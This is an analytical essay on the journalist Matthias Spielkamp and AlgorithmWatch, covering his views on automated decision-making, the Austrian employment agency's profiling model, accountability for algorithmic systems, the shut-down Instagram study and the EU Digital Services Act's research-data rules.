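# Matthias Spielkamp's writing and positions on algorithms, platforms and AI

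## From copyright journalism to AlgorithmWatch

Matthias Spielkamp is a German journalist and the executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how companies and public authorities use software to make decisions about people, and campaigns for rules on that use. He founded it with three colleagues around the start of 2016, after about a decade of writing on copyright and the internet. Since then he has mainly written about automated decision-making (ADM), which means handing all or part of a decision to software that applies a decision model designed by people, as when a lender uses a credit score. He prefers this term to "AI". He also comments on EU law for platforms and AI, and on warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe.

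Spielkamp came to these subjects as a reporter. His current AlgorithmWatch biography lists master's degrees in philosophy from the Free University of Berlin and in journalism from the University of Colorado in Boulder. *Matthias Spielkamp*, a profile by the German whistleblower support group Whistleblower-Netzwerk, lists MIT Technology Review, the weekly Die Zeit and the business magazine brand eins among the outlets that published his articles.

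### iRights.info

Spielkamp co-founded and published iRights.info, an online magazine that explains copyright and internet law to non-lawyers. It won a Grimme Online Award, a German prize for online publishing, in 2006. The project also produced a book, *Urheberrecht im Alltag* ("Copyright in everyday life"), which Spielkamp co-edited with Djordjevic, Gehring and others. It has chapters on private copying, editing other people's works and making one's own. The federal ministry then in charge of consumer protection paid for most of the texts. Kreutzer, another co-editor, reported in a submission to the Bundestag, the German parliament, that exchanges with the site's users had shown great uncertainty about the law, including how the right to make private copies related to technical copy protection.

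The firmest political statement under the iRights.info name is also by Till Kreutzer, not Spielkamp. When the government proposed a new right for press publishers over the online use of their material, Kreutzer (2013), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Siebenten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Urheberrechtsgesetzes*, rejected it outright as unnecessary, unjustified and likely to cause massive collateral damage. Spielkamp's record on copyright is more tentative. He wrote a critical piece for brand eins on digital rights management, the technical locks that stop buyers from copying music or films; a guide to music law on the conference site of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, credits it as a source. But he has admitted to being undecided on intellectual property as a whole. Asked about companies that keep their algorithms secret, he told the interviewer Odenthal (2018), in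 *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?*, that some activists and serious scientists think innovation would do fine without patents or trade secrets, that this is a minority opinion, and that he had never been able to make up his mind. He took the legal protection of secrets as a settled social choice and focused instead on who is entitled to inspect the algorithms, and in which cases.

He was much surer about data. In the same interview he called the idea of owning "my data" close to untenable. His parents know his date of birth and his neighbours can see when he leaves the house, so he cannot exclude others from these facts as an owner could. He wanted to limit collection instead. People should be able to switch off their phones without Google knowing where they are, and then there would be no location data to argue over. His argument works against exclusive ownership, but not against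 the weaker claim that people should have some rights over data about them, which he did not dispute.

### Founding a watchdog without money

Spielkamp has given two accounts of how AlgorithmWatch began. One is in his chapter *AlgorithmWatch* (2017), on what a watchdog organisation can do for algorithmic accountability. That account begins in early 2015 with a paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos on how journalists can investigate "black boxes", systems whose workings outsiders cannot see. The paper started a debate among a small international community of journalists, and four people began to think about how to draw attention to the issue in Europe.

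The account he gave Odenthal starts earlier and is less flattering. He had spent four years asking donors to fund workshops on the role of journalists in holding algorithms to account, and the donors did not understand what he meant. He then applied to the Volkswagen Foundation with Lorenz Matzat and Katharina Zweig, in a bid that included a project on predictive policing (software that forecasts crime), but the foundation turned them down. Later, Matzat emailed to say that he had reserved the domain and the Twitter name "Algorithmwatch", and that settled the matter for Spielkamp. The two accounts are broadly compatible if the paper supplied a method for work he was already trying to fund.

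The fourth founder was Lorena Jaume-Palasí. Slides by Jaume-Palasí, Matzat and colleagues (2016) for re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, describe her as a legal philosopher at LMU Munich, Matzat as a data journalist, Spielkamp as a journalist and Zweig as a professor of algorithmics. Odenthal dates the founding to the end of 2015, while BOKU's *AlgorithmWatch* (2017), a Vienna university's report of a talk by Spielkamp, dates it to 2016.

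Having failed to get money for a plan, the founders published their principles first. Spielkamp's reasoning was that if they could show a public need to discuss the subject, funding would follow, and about a year later it did. The text they published, AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto*, has five theses:

- ADM is never neutral.
- Whoever creates an ADM system is responsible for its results, and the designer is not the only creator.
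- People must be able to understand ADM, or it cannot be under democratic control.
- Democratic societies have a duty to bring that understanding about, through technology, regulation and oversight institutions.
- Society has to decide how much of its freedom ADM may pre-empt.

This is a joint text, though Spielkamp presented parts of it in his own talks, so it is reasonable to hold him to it.

The manifesto also defines ADM (there short for "algorithmic decision making") as a sequence. People design a procedure for gathering data and carry it out. They then design algorithms that analyse the data, interpret the results according to a human-defined model, and act automatically according to a second human-defined model. Taken literally, the last step would exclude some of the cases Spielkamp cares about most. He told Odenthal, for example, about an American risk score that judges consult before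 they decide whether to release an offender, so the software itself does not act. Spielkamp was aware of this, and spoke in the interview of "decision-preparation" alongside decision-making. AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement* also includes systems that merely predict human behaviour, and this broader definition is the one that matches the organisation's work.

### What to watch, and who pays

Spielkamp reminded his Vienna audience that spam filters, navigation systems and aircraft autopilots had run on algorithms for decades, and that a society which rejected such systems on principle would give up real benefits. He called automated border control, risk forecasts about offenders and regional crime prediction potentially dangerous. *Holding algorithms accountable to protect fundamental rights* (Spielkamp, 2016), a set of slides for a United Nations internet forum, lists "less discrimination"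 among the opportunities and "discrimination" among the risks. If the same technology can reduce discrimination or cause it, a watchdog cannot choose its targets by type of technology.

The 2017 chapter lists choosing what to watch among the organisation's unsolved problems, along with how to evaluate a chosen system and where to find funding. That June, in *S&D Roundtable on the Algorithmic Opportunities, Transparency and Accountability*, Spielkamp (2017) told the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament that there were no agreed criteria for telling ADM systems apart, and he proposed an initial classification. One group of systems concerns individual goods and includes services that people choose for themselves and services that affect a person but are used by a third party. The other group concerns societal goods, which he divided into the framework of society and collective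 goods. Presumably, a navigation app would be a service people choose for themselves, while a credit score would be a service used by a third party, since the bank is the customer and the score affects the applicant.

The sorting is useful because it separates the user of a system from the person it affects. But it is a weak way to set priorities because it doesn't measure how badly a wrong decision hurts or how many people it reaches, and a watchdog with a small staff needs to know both.

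Spielkamp's 2016 slides list journalism, computer science, law, campaigning and philosophy as ways to investigate an algorithm, and work through a case from New York. The city's education department had used a "value-added model" since 2007 to rank about 15 percent of its teachers. The model was supposed to control for pupils' earlier performance and isolate the teacher's contribution. A freedom-of-information request made the scores public, and they showed a correlation of only 24 percent between the same teacher's results with different pupils or classes. A score that measured the teacher should have stayed fairly stable from one class to the next. Outsiders could therefore show that the ranking was very noisy without seeing the code, if they could get the output.

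That is much harder with a private company, as AlgorithmWatch found with OpenSCHUFA, a joint project with the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany on the country's best-known credit bureau, Schufa. The organisers asked citizens to request their own Schufa records and donate them for analysis. By October 2018, Spielkamp told Odenthal, more than 27,000 people had requested their records and about 2,900 had uploaded them. He conceded that many of the donors came from the organisers' own "bubble" and were comfortably off, without a bad score. That is a serious flaw, because any unfairness would matter most to the people missing from the sample.

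More than 1,800 supporters paid for OpenSCHUFA through a crowdfunding campaign that raised nearly 44,000 euros. AlgorithmWatch otherwise relied mainly on project grants at the time, and Spielkamp named the Bertelsmann Foundation, the Hans Böckler Foundation and the Open Society Foundation as its backers. A watchdog that depends on project grants investigates what funders will pay for, so its funding and its choice of targets are hard to separate, as the predictive policing bid had already shown.

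AlgorithmWatch also addressed the problem of choice by surveying the whole field. It published *Automating Society*, a report on automated decision-making across Europe, in January 2019. According to Arena for Journalism in Europe's *algorithm network*, AlgorithmWatch asked Arena's director, Brigitte Alfter, to assemble a team of journalists and academics, who prepared the report over the autumn of 2018. Spielkamp is the editor of the *Automating Society* series, but its findings are primarily the work of the people who researched them.

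The organisation has since won several German prizes, including the Theodor Heuss Medal in 2018 and the German Award for Consumer Protection in 2024. Spielkamp is now a shareholder as well as executive director, and is president of the Swiss sister organisation. None of the other three founders is currently listed as a shareholder.

### Advisory roles

Spielkamp's standing also rests on many outside posts. The biographies that list them are nearly a single source, because CPDP's *Matthias Spielkamp*, from a data protection conference, and Internet Policy Review's *Matthias Spielkamp* share whole sentences with AlgorithmWatch's page. They do distinguish the bodies he has sat on from those he has spoken to.

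| Body | His role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Member | 2020–2022 |
| Reporters Without Borders, German section | Member of the governing board | In post by 2018; still listed |
| Stiftung Warentest (consumer testing) | Advisory council, later governing board | Advisory council in 2018; board now |
| Whistleblower-Netzwerk | Member of the advisory council | In post by 2018; still listed |
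| German Internet Governance Forum | Steering committee co-chair for academia and civil society | Listed in 2018 |
| German UNESCO Commission | Member of the expert committee on communication and information | Still listed |
| Advisory council to Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, the national platform regulator | Member, by election of the Bundestag | 2024–2026 |
| Committees of the Bundestag, the European Parliament and the Council of Europe | Witness | Bundestag by 2018; others undated |

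The Global Partnership on AI is an international initiative that governments launched in 2020 to bring experts together on the responsible use of AI. Its formal members are states, so Spielkamp's membership presumably means a place among its experts. The biographies do not mention a working group.

According to his biographies, Spielkamp has testified before committees of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, but they don't specify which ones. An obvious candidate is MSI-AUT, the expert committee on the human rights dimensions of automated data processing and artificial intelligence, which worked on his subject in 2018 and 2019. He is not among the thirteen members listed in the Council of Europe's *Committee Members* (2018). Nor is he on the attendance lists for the committee's four meetings, which are in the Council's *Participants*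 (2018) for March 2018, *Meeting Report* (2018) for September 2018, *Meeting Report* (2019) for March 2019 and *Meeting Report* (2019) for September 2019. Reporters Without Borders sent Daniel Mossbrucker, from its German section, to the first meeting. These records show no role for Spielkamp in MSI-AUT's work, but he may well have testified before another Council committee.

Besides two studies and a declaration on manipulation by algorithms, MSI-AUT drafted a recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. It received more than 50 sets of outside comments on the draft. Its members agreed on a final text by consensus in September 2019, and the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 8 April 2020. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) does not bind governments as a treaty would. It recommends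 that they review their laws and their own use of such systems, give supervisory bodies the resources and authority to investigate, and refuse systems whose use carries a high risk of irreversible damage or that are too opaque for human control to be practical.

The recommendation also includes the kind of test that Spielkamp's 2017 categories lacked. It treats a use as "high risk" if the decision can have serious consequences for individuals, or if people have no alternative to the system and their rights are therefore especially likely to be infringed. Spielkamp had made a similar point in 2018, when he told Odenthal, using Facebook as his example, that full disclosure of what a service does with personal data is of limited use to someone who has no alternative to it.

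## Who is responsible when software decides

Spielkamp (2019) answers this question most fully in *Mind The Algorithm*, an essay for the Austrian newspaper Die Presse. He argues that people stay responsible for what software decides, and that everyone is entitled to a say in whether to use it.

Spielkamp thinks the term "AI" misleads people into imagining a machine that thinks roughly as they do. He says they are actually dealing with statistical processes whose results look like the results of thought. A computer that wins at chess has no purpose, creativity or autonomy. He therefore prefers the term ADM, because the machine only carries out a model that people made. For example, a car avoids obstacles because its developers decided that it should, even if it learns to recognise them better over time. Spielkamp concludes that responsibility for the effects "always lies with people, not machines",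 and that "the computer decided" is always a false excuse. Because people make these decisions, he considers them a political matter that anyone can discuss without a degree in mathematics or computer science.

Spielkamp's conclusion about responsibility doesn't need his opening claim about machine intelligence, which is the part of the essay most open to dispute. However clever a machine is, the official who puts it in charge of welfare claims still has to answer for doing so. The argument depends much more on the step from "people designed the model" to "people made the decision".

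### How "Automating Society" gathered its evidence

The essay opens with a company that asks job applicants for their email password to build a personality profile from their messages. The example comes from AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019), a survey edited by Spielkamp. Its contributors described the public debate about automated decision-making (ADM) in 12 EU countries, along with each country's proposed rules, supervisory bodies and systems already in use. They counted simple scoring rules as well as anything sold as AI, and usually included borderline cases.

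Each contributor had about five days, which left no time for investigative research, freedom-of-information requests, or pressing companies and authorities that refused to answer. The survey is good evidence that ADM was already widespread in Europe, which was its first aim, but much weaker evidence of how any one system worked.

In its email example, the introduction, which Spielkamp signed with Brigitte Alfter and Ralph Müller-Eiselt, repeats the Finnish company's claim that basically no candidate ever refused. Six months later, in the last paragraph of his essay, Spielkamp disclosed that the company had never had any customers. He argued that the offer raised the same political question either way. That is true, but the editors had presented a sales pitch as something that was happening to jobseekers.

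### The Austrian jobseeker model

The essay's main example is much better documented. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a model to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. In *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, Bachberger-Strolz traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for dealing with it.

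The contractors who built the model describe its two forecasts in a public document, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018). The short-term forecast is the probability that a jobseeker will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and those who score above 66 percent go into the "high" group. The long-term forecast is the probability of at least 180 days within two years, and those who score below 25 percent go into the "low" group. Everyone else goes into the "medium" group.

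The method is logistic regression, which adds up weights for a person's characteristics and converts the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). The contractors estimated the weights from past cases. Their printed example of the short-term forecast starts with an Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling, a service occupation, a steady work record and a home in a district with a good labour market. His sum is 0.10, which gives a probability of 52 percent. Being a woman subtracts 0.14. Having care duties subtracts another 0.15, but the model applies this only to women. The table shows the calculation for him and for an older, better-trained jobseeker.

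| Jobseeker | Man, with or without children | Woman without care duties | Woman with care duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, as above | 52% (medium) | 49% (medium) | 45% (medium) |
| Same, but aged 30–49, with an apprenticeship and one short earlier spell of unemployment | 71% (high) | 68% (high) | 65% (medium) |

*The groups assume that the long-term forecast is at least 25 percent.*

In the second row, care duties alone move the woman into the medium group, unlike a father with the same record. That group was due to receive the most support, so here the negative weight would have worked in her favour. The weight could harm her at the lower threshold by moving her into the low group, but that depends on the long-term equation, which Holl and colleagues did not publish. They did publish group sizes for people with a complete record at the start of unemployment. The high group included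 39 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women, and the low group included 3 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women.

The agency's fullest defence is a letter from its chairman, Herbert Buchinger, to Austria's equal-treatment ombud. In AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), Buchinger wrote that women were underrepresented in the low group. This is compatible with the figures above because he was describing everyone then unemployed, and the model adds to women's scores after a long spell without work. He also wrote that care duties counted only for women because, in the agency's data, they made no difference to whether men found work.

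Buchinger's main argument was about scarce resources. Long courses tend to prolong unemployment for people who will soon find work anyway, so the agency wanted to stop offering them to the high group. People in the low group would be able to choose outside centres with counselling at least twice as intensive. Advisers could overrule the score, and special programmes for women, older people and disabled people would continue. He conceded that a low score might exclude someone from particular programmes, such as intensive training for skilled work, and that this could indirectly disadvantage protected groups. He thought the agency's legal duty to spend effectively would justify that. Marte-Huainigg (2020) adds in training slides for staff, *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, that the system reveals disadvantage in the labour market but does not cause it.

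Spielkamp accepts that many people would support the aim of targeting help. He objects that the weights record the status quo, including its unfairness to women with care duties, and that the agency then uses this record to shape people's futures. He does not accept the forecast's accuracy as a defence because, in his view, politics should make the world fairer. He writes that people at the AMS decided to perpetuate an injustice and that the algorithm merely implements their decision.

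He is right that there was a decision, and the thresholds show it best. Buchinger wrote that the agency had set them at 66 and 25 percent to reach an accuracy of about 80 percent for the high group and 85 percent for the low one. In *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2019) reports the same objection from the mathematician Paola Lopez, that the cut-offs had technical reasons and no basis in employment policy. At the start, about 4 percent of 440,000 fully documented cases landed in the low group, and 15 percent of those forecasts were wrong, so in roughly 2,600 cases a person placed in the low group went on to find enough work.

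It is less certain than Spielkamp suggests that the system would have made inequality worse. He writes that the low group would receive less support, but the agency planned to give it more counselling and less of the expensive training. The effect depends on how much that training would have helped the people denied it. The agency's case has the same gap, because a forecast of whether someone will find work does not show how much a course would improve her chances, which the agency would need to know to target courses well.

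### What became of the system

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day advisers would have had to start using it. The authority found that the system lacked an adequate legal basis and breached Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in principle forbids decisions with serious effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing. The AMS appealed and won in December 2020 because its advisers made the final decisions.

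In an interview before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Spielkamp expected trouble with Article 22. He asked his interviewer, Sterniczky, to imagine a bank that grants mortgages to people who score above 97 percent. If an applicant scores 96.8, the employee will most likely refuse, because anything else would need a special justification. Article 22 still does not cover the decision, because it is not fully automated.

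In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in a case about Schufa, the credit bureau that AlgorithmWatch had investigated. The court held that a score is itself the decision if the bank's action depends heavily on it. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) applied this to the jobseeker model in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It ruled that Article 22 still applies when an adviser has the final say, if the score largely determines the outcome. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established how much the score counted.

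On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS a second time, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, it did so because advisers had to interview each jobseeker, were trained to judge cases independently, and could correct the score without the system changing it back. But the agency had already deleted its work in 2020 to comply with the ban, at a cost of about 2.5 million euros. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the agency's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead.

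Because compulsory use never began, the court had to rely mostly on the agency's rules and training. A pilot comparison that Buchinger described provides a little evidence about the advisers' own judgement. They agreed with the model in three cases out of four and were slightly more pessimistic where they differed. So advisers can form their own view, but the comparison doesn't show how often they would have overruled a score under time pressure.

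The AMS and Spielkamp both say that people decide, but the AMS means the adviser, while Spielkamp means those who chose the model and what would follow from being placed in each group. The 2025 ruling settles only the adviser's part. Even an adviser who is completely free to decide each case works within a policy on who gets expensive training.

### SABRE and the case for disclosure

Spielkamp traces the problem back to airline tickets. In 1957 IBM began to develop SABRE, a booking system for American Airlines, to replace a slow and error-prone manual process. Other airlines later used it too, and American began to manipulate the display to favour its own flights. When the US Congress questioned the airline's president, Robert Crandall, in 1983, he unapologetically called the extra market share "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place". The US responded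 in 1984 with a rule, quoted in *Automating Society*, that let anyone who asked learn the criteria a booking system used to rank flights, the weight of each criterion, and the specifications behind the algorithm.

That rule protected people buying tickets, but Spielkamp argues that by 2019 governments were withholding such information about systems that affected people's rights far more. The Dutch government kept its algorithm for detecting welfare fraud secret even after a freedom-of-information request. In Poland, civil society groups had to go to court for information about a system that had sorted unemployed people since 2014.

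The AMS did better. It published the criteria and weights for part of its system, which is roughly what the 1984 rule required of airlines. Without them, nobody outside the agency could work out the percentages in the table above. But according to Kayser-Bril, the agency released only two of its 96 models.

Spielkamp sets out three objections to demands for transparency:

- Companies usually protect such systems as trade secrets.
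- Publishing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone can describe what a system does without it, and the code reveals little without the data, particularly if the system keeps learning.
- Transparency alone is useless, because it gives people no way to object or claim damages.

"All this is correct," he writes, but he still calls transparency a vital precondition for using automated systems in a democracy. People have to know why an authority wants a system, whom it affects, who built it and on what assumptions. They need this information to decide whether to allow the system at all, how much more they need to know, and what oversight and rights of appeal it requires.

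He concedes less than he seems to. He would require a company that wants to sell such a system to show its code to experts sworn to secrecy if the public thought it necessary, so trade secrecy would not prevent scrutiny. He already agreed with the point about code, having told Sterniczky that a system's purpose, models and data matter more. The lack of redress is the serious objection, and the Polish case supports it. The government abandoned the system only after the audit office found it inefficient and discriminatory and the Constitutional Court found its legal basis insufficient. Campaigners needed the information to make their case, but only institutions with legal powers could end the system.

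### Which people must answer

The essay leaves open who exactly is responsible when many people had a part in a decision. Michele Loi, of the University of Zurich, and Spielkamp address this question in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), where they treat automation as delegation. In the ideal case, a person hands a task to a system that does only what she intends, and she understands how relying on it affects her beliefs. She then keeps full responsibility. They describe three common ways in which practice falls short of this ideal.

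One is distributed responsibility. A recruiter relies on software that rates CVs because her managers push it, give her little time and have not trained her in its limits, so she is not solely to blame for an unfair result. Another is induced acceptance, as when all of someone's friends are on a social network designed to hold her attention, so she uses it too. The last is acceptance through ignorance. Their example is a man who is unknowingly placed in the control group of a dating app's experiment, is given the match the app rates worst, and finds a partner by luck, without being in control.

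By their definition, accountability requires someone who is responsible, who can and must give reasons to a party entitled to ask for them, and who can face some sanction, even if only blame. The recruiter may give her reasons honestly and still explain nothing, because she doesn't know that the software is unsuitable. A rejected candidate may be able to question her but not her managers or the software company. Similarly, a jobseeker in the Austrian system could dispute the group she was assigned to with an adviser or an ombudsperson, but neither had set the thresholds.

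The paper also gives transparency a firmer basis than the essay did. If disclosure is valuable only because it improves behaviour, the case for it depends on evidence of improvement, which can be hard to find. The paper adds an argument from democracy. If a software company quietly builds better principles into a public system than the government asked for, the result is still a benign technocracy, even if everyone benefits, because the company does not answer to the public. Citizens are therefore entitled to an explanation whether or not it improves anything. Loi and Spielkamp admit that this argument may not persuade people if the public lacks the interest or skill to use what it learns.

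Their other route is through auditors, who need a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. Somebody, perhaps a court, also needs the power to punish a refusal. This partly answers the objection about redress. When Loi and Spielkamp read 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector, they found that several described something like auditing, but with little clarity about what entitles auditors to answers or what audits are for. Because they only compared documents, they could not show whether audits work in practice.

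### Systems that learn from data

Loi and Spielkamp doubt that opaque models make accountability impossible, or even pose a special problem for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued the opposite in 2004, when he described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee. The developers of a learning system choose its goal, data and training method, but they do not write the rule it ends up with, and they may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. If the system harms someone even though its developers and operator were careful, then on this argument nobody is responsible, because no person controlled or foresaw the outcome and we cannot blame the machine.

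Spielkamp's car example does not resolve this. His claim holds for the system's goal but not for many of its particular outputs. The developers decided that the car should avoid obstacles, but nobody decided that it should fail to recognise a pedestrian as one, which may well be the cause of a serious accident.

Even the Austrian model involved some learning, since its deduction of 0.14 for being a woman came from past cases and nobody at the AMS chose it. People did choose to include gender, to define success as a number of days in work, and to tie support to the result. They could also read the figure and decide whether to use it. They could not judge a single weight in a large neural network this way, which makes the responsibility gap harder to dismiss.

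The best reply is that people can be responsible for a system without controlling each output. Someone who deploys an unpredictable system knows that it will make mistakes, even if she can't say which. The AMS knew that about 15 in 100 of its low forecasts would be wrong. It could therefore answer for accepting that error rate, for how a wrong forecast would harm a person, and for how that person could get it corrected. The core of this argument is Loi and Spielkamp's point that delegating a task to a machine remains the person's own action. The same reasoning might extend to autonomous AI agents, though the more freely a system acts, the less anyone can predict about its mistakes.

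This reply establishes that someone has a duty to explain, repair and compensate, but there isn't always someone to blame. A careful developer may have taken a reasonable risk that went badly, as happens with medicines and bridges. Spielkamp's position is convincing as a rule about who must answer for a system, but the claim that "every automated decision is a human decision" is too strong as a description.

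He has not qualified his 2019 argument since. His 2023 article *Diese Auswahl ist im System nicht möglich*, for the German environment and development network Forum Umwelt und Entwicklung, repeats it almost word for word, including the sentences about self-learning cars. It still describes the 1984 rule as 35 years old. The introductory text is sharper and says that the debate about AI distracts from the decisive questions and mainly serves corporate interests. The article drops the Austrian case and the three objections to transparency, and does not use the distinctions he had worked out with Loi. It still opens with the company that wanted applicants' email passwords, but no longer mentions that the company never had a customer.

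## EU rules for platforms and AI

Spielkamp thinks debates about regulating technology tend to go wrong in two ways, which he described in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch*. At the time of the interview, the EU was still negotiating its two main laws in this field. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, and the AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk.

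He calls the first error "the strategy to perplex", in which companies claim that their technology is too complex for anyone else to understand, and therefore to regulate. Spielkamp answers with the example of software that detects skin cancer much less reliably in people of colour. Whoever discovers this does not have to explain the cause, because it is the developer's job to build a system that does not discriminate.

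The second error is to treat a technology as separate from the society that uses it. Facial recognition has often been less accurate for people of colour than for white people. If the police use it for surveillance, making it equally accurate for everyone makes the surveillance more effective, including against the people the change was meant to help. Spielkamp would prohibit that use instead.

The software in both examples works worse for people of colour, yet he wants to repair one system and ban the other. The difference is who benefits from accuracy. A patient gains from a correct diagnosis, while a passer-by usually gains nothing when a camera correctly identifies her. This is a good reason not to allow a system just because it is accurate. But it doesn't settle whether a ban is right, because surveillance can also help the police find a missing child or a murderer. Where a government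 does allow surveillance, accuracy still matters, since a false match can get an innocent person arrested.

His answer to the companies also assumes that outsiders can find the fault. AlgorithmWatch learned how hard that can be when it studied Instagram.

### The Instagram study

AlgorithmWatch launched the study on 3 March 2020 with several European news organisations. Over 14 months, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied the posts in their Instagram feeds and sent them to a database. The researchers used the posts to study which pictures and videos Instagram put first. They concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that fitted particular body ideals, and that politicians probably reached more people if they left text out of their posts. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both findings.

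AlgorithmWatch conceded that this was not a precise audit of the algorithm. The volunteers were also self-selected, like the donors to its earlier credit-score project. Since each user gets a different feed, the results may not hold for other people.

Facebook objected on three grounds. It told AlgorithmWatch in May 2020 and again in March 2021 that the method was flawed, but did not list the flaws. In early May 2021 it added that the add-on broke its terms of service, which forbid automated data collection. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing what Facebook had shown them. Facebook also argued that the project violated the EU's data protection law, because the feeds contained posts by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch said that its server deleted such data on arrival and that anyone could check this in the published code.

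The privacy objection is the most serious, because a volunteer cannot consent on behalf of the people she follows. Deleting their data immediately greatly reduces the risk to them, but the data still reached the server, and no court ever ruled on whether that was lawful.

According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the matter was not resolved. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. On 13 July 2021 it ended the project and deleted its data, though its media partners kept anonymised versions. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* quotes Facebook's reply: "We did not threaten to sue them." The company said it had only wanted the researchers to comply with its terms and continue. The quoted phrase does not mention a court, but a small non-profit could reasonably expect legal action to follow.

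Spielkamp told the story in stronger terms at a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee in February 2024. AlgorithmWatch had called the message a "thinly veiled threat", but he called it an undisguised one, according to the transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2024). He also said the data had been sufficient to show that Instagram systematically ranked posts by the far-right party AfD above those of other parties before the federal election. AlgorithmWatch did not list this finding in its 2021 account of the shutdown, and wrote that without independent research and rigorous controls by regulators, nobody could know whether Instagram favoured particular political opinions. Spielkamp may have been relying on a later analysis. Even so, a higher rank would not prove that Instagram favoured the party, because AfD posts may have drawn more reactions from users.

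### A legal right to data

Spielkamp told the committee that AlgorithmWatch had used Facebook's threat to campaign for a right to research data in the DSA. He already regarded transparency as a precondition for using automated systems in a democracy, and Article 40 of the DSA turns part of that idea into a procedure. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

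1. Researchers apply through an EU portal. Their project must concern a systemic risk, such as a risk to elections, fundamental rights or public health. They disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and explain how they will protect the data.
2. A Digital Services Coordinator (DSC), the national authority that enforces the DSA, vets them. The final decision lies with the DSC of the country where the platform has its EU base, which for Instagram is Ireland.
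3. If that DSC approves, it requests the data from the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets.

The procedure started slowly. AlgorithmWatch filed a request about Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on 17 February 2024, the day the DSA became fully applicable. But the European Commission did not adopt the detailed rules until July 2025. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026.

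Pierri and colleagues, who had helped to prepare the procedure, foresaw further obstacles. Researchers do not know what data the platforms hold. They often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to get through the application for data. Some platforms proposed that researchers state their hypotheses and let the company test them. Prabhat Agarwal, the Commission official responsible for enforcing the DSA, was more positive, telling the German DSC's advisory council in October 2025 that the largest platforms generally cooperated well, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 6. Sitzung des Beirates* (2025).

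Article 40 can give researchers internal data that no add-on could capture, but the company supplies the data and an authority must approve the question beforehand. It does not replace projects like the Instagram study, because an add-on records what people saw without relying on the company. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch argued that researchers could not trust data from Facebook. It pointed out that almost half of the British advertisements in Facebook's public archive had disappeared days before the 2019 general election.

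Spielkamp also said chatbots change so quickly that a researcher's question may be out of date before the data arrive, so he asked the committee to let researchers adapt their questions while a request was in progress. In autumn 2023, AlgorithmWatch had asked Bing Chat about the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, and he reported that 30 percent of its answers were wrong or misleading.

### The German law and the advisory council

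The hearing was about the German law to implement the DSA. The committee filed AlgorithmWatch's written evidence under Spielkamp's name, but his colleague Pia Sombetzki wrote it. In *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschuss für Digitales am 21. Februar 2024*, Sombetzki (2024) welcomed the plan to put the DSC at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, and not to split its powers with the Federal Office of Justice, but in the medium term she wanted a separate and fully independent agency. She also welcomed the plan to give civil society eight of the 16 seats on the DSC's advisory council.

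Spielkamp spoke mainly about the research budget and the council's influence. The bill provided 300,000 euros a year for research. He pointed out that the Instagram study had cost about 80,000 euros, and a larger project on YouTube and TikTok about 1.2 million. Sombetzki asked for at least 3 million. Spielkamp also feared that the council would be a "toothless tiger", a phrase another witness had already used, and he wanted clear rules on what the regulator must do with the council's opinions.

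Spielkamp's criticism of the Federal Criminal Police Office's staffing plans was weaker. The police expected platforms to report 720,000 suspected crimes a year and wanted 450 positions to handle them, while the bill gave the DSC only 70.6 additional positions. Spielkamp called the forecast massively exaggerated because, he said, platforms had so far passed on only a low three-digit number of cases. Sombetzki's statement puts the existing caseload at about 6,000 a year. The two figures may count different things, but hers is the safer one to compare with the forecast. Even by her figure, the police expected a 120-fold increase, which the government had not explained.

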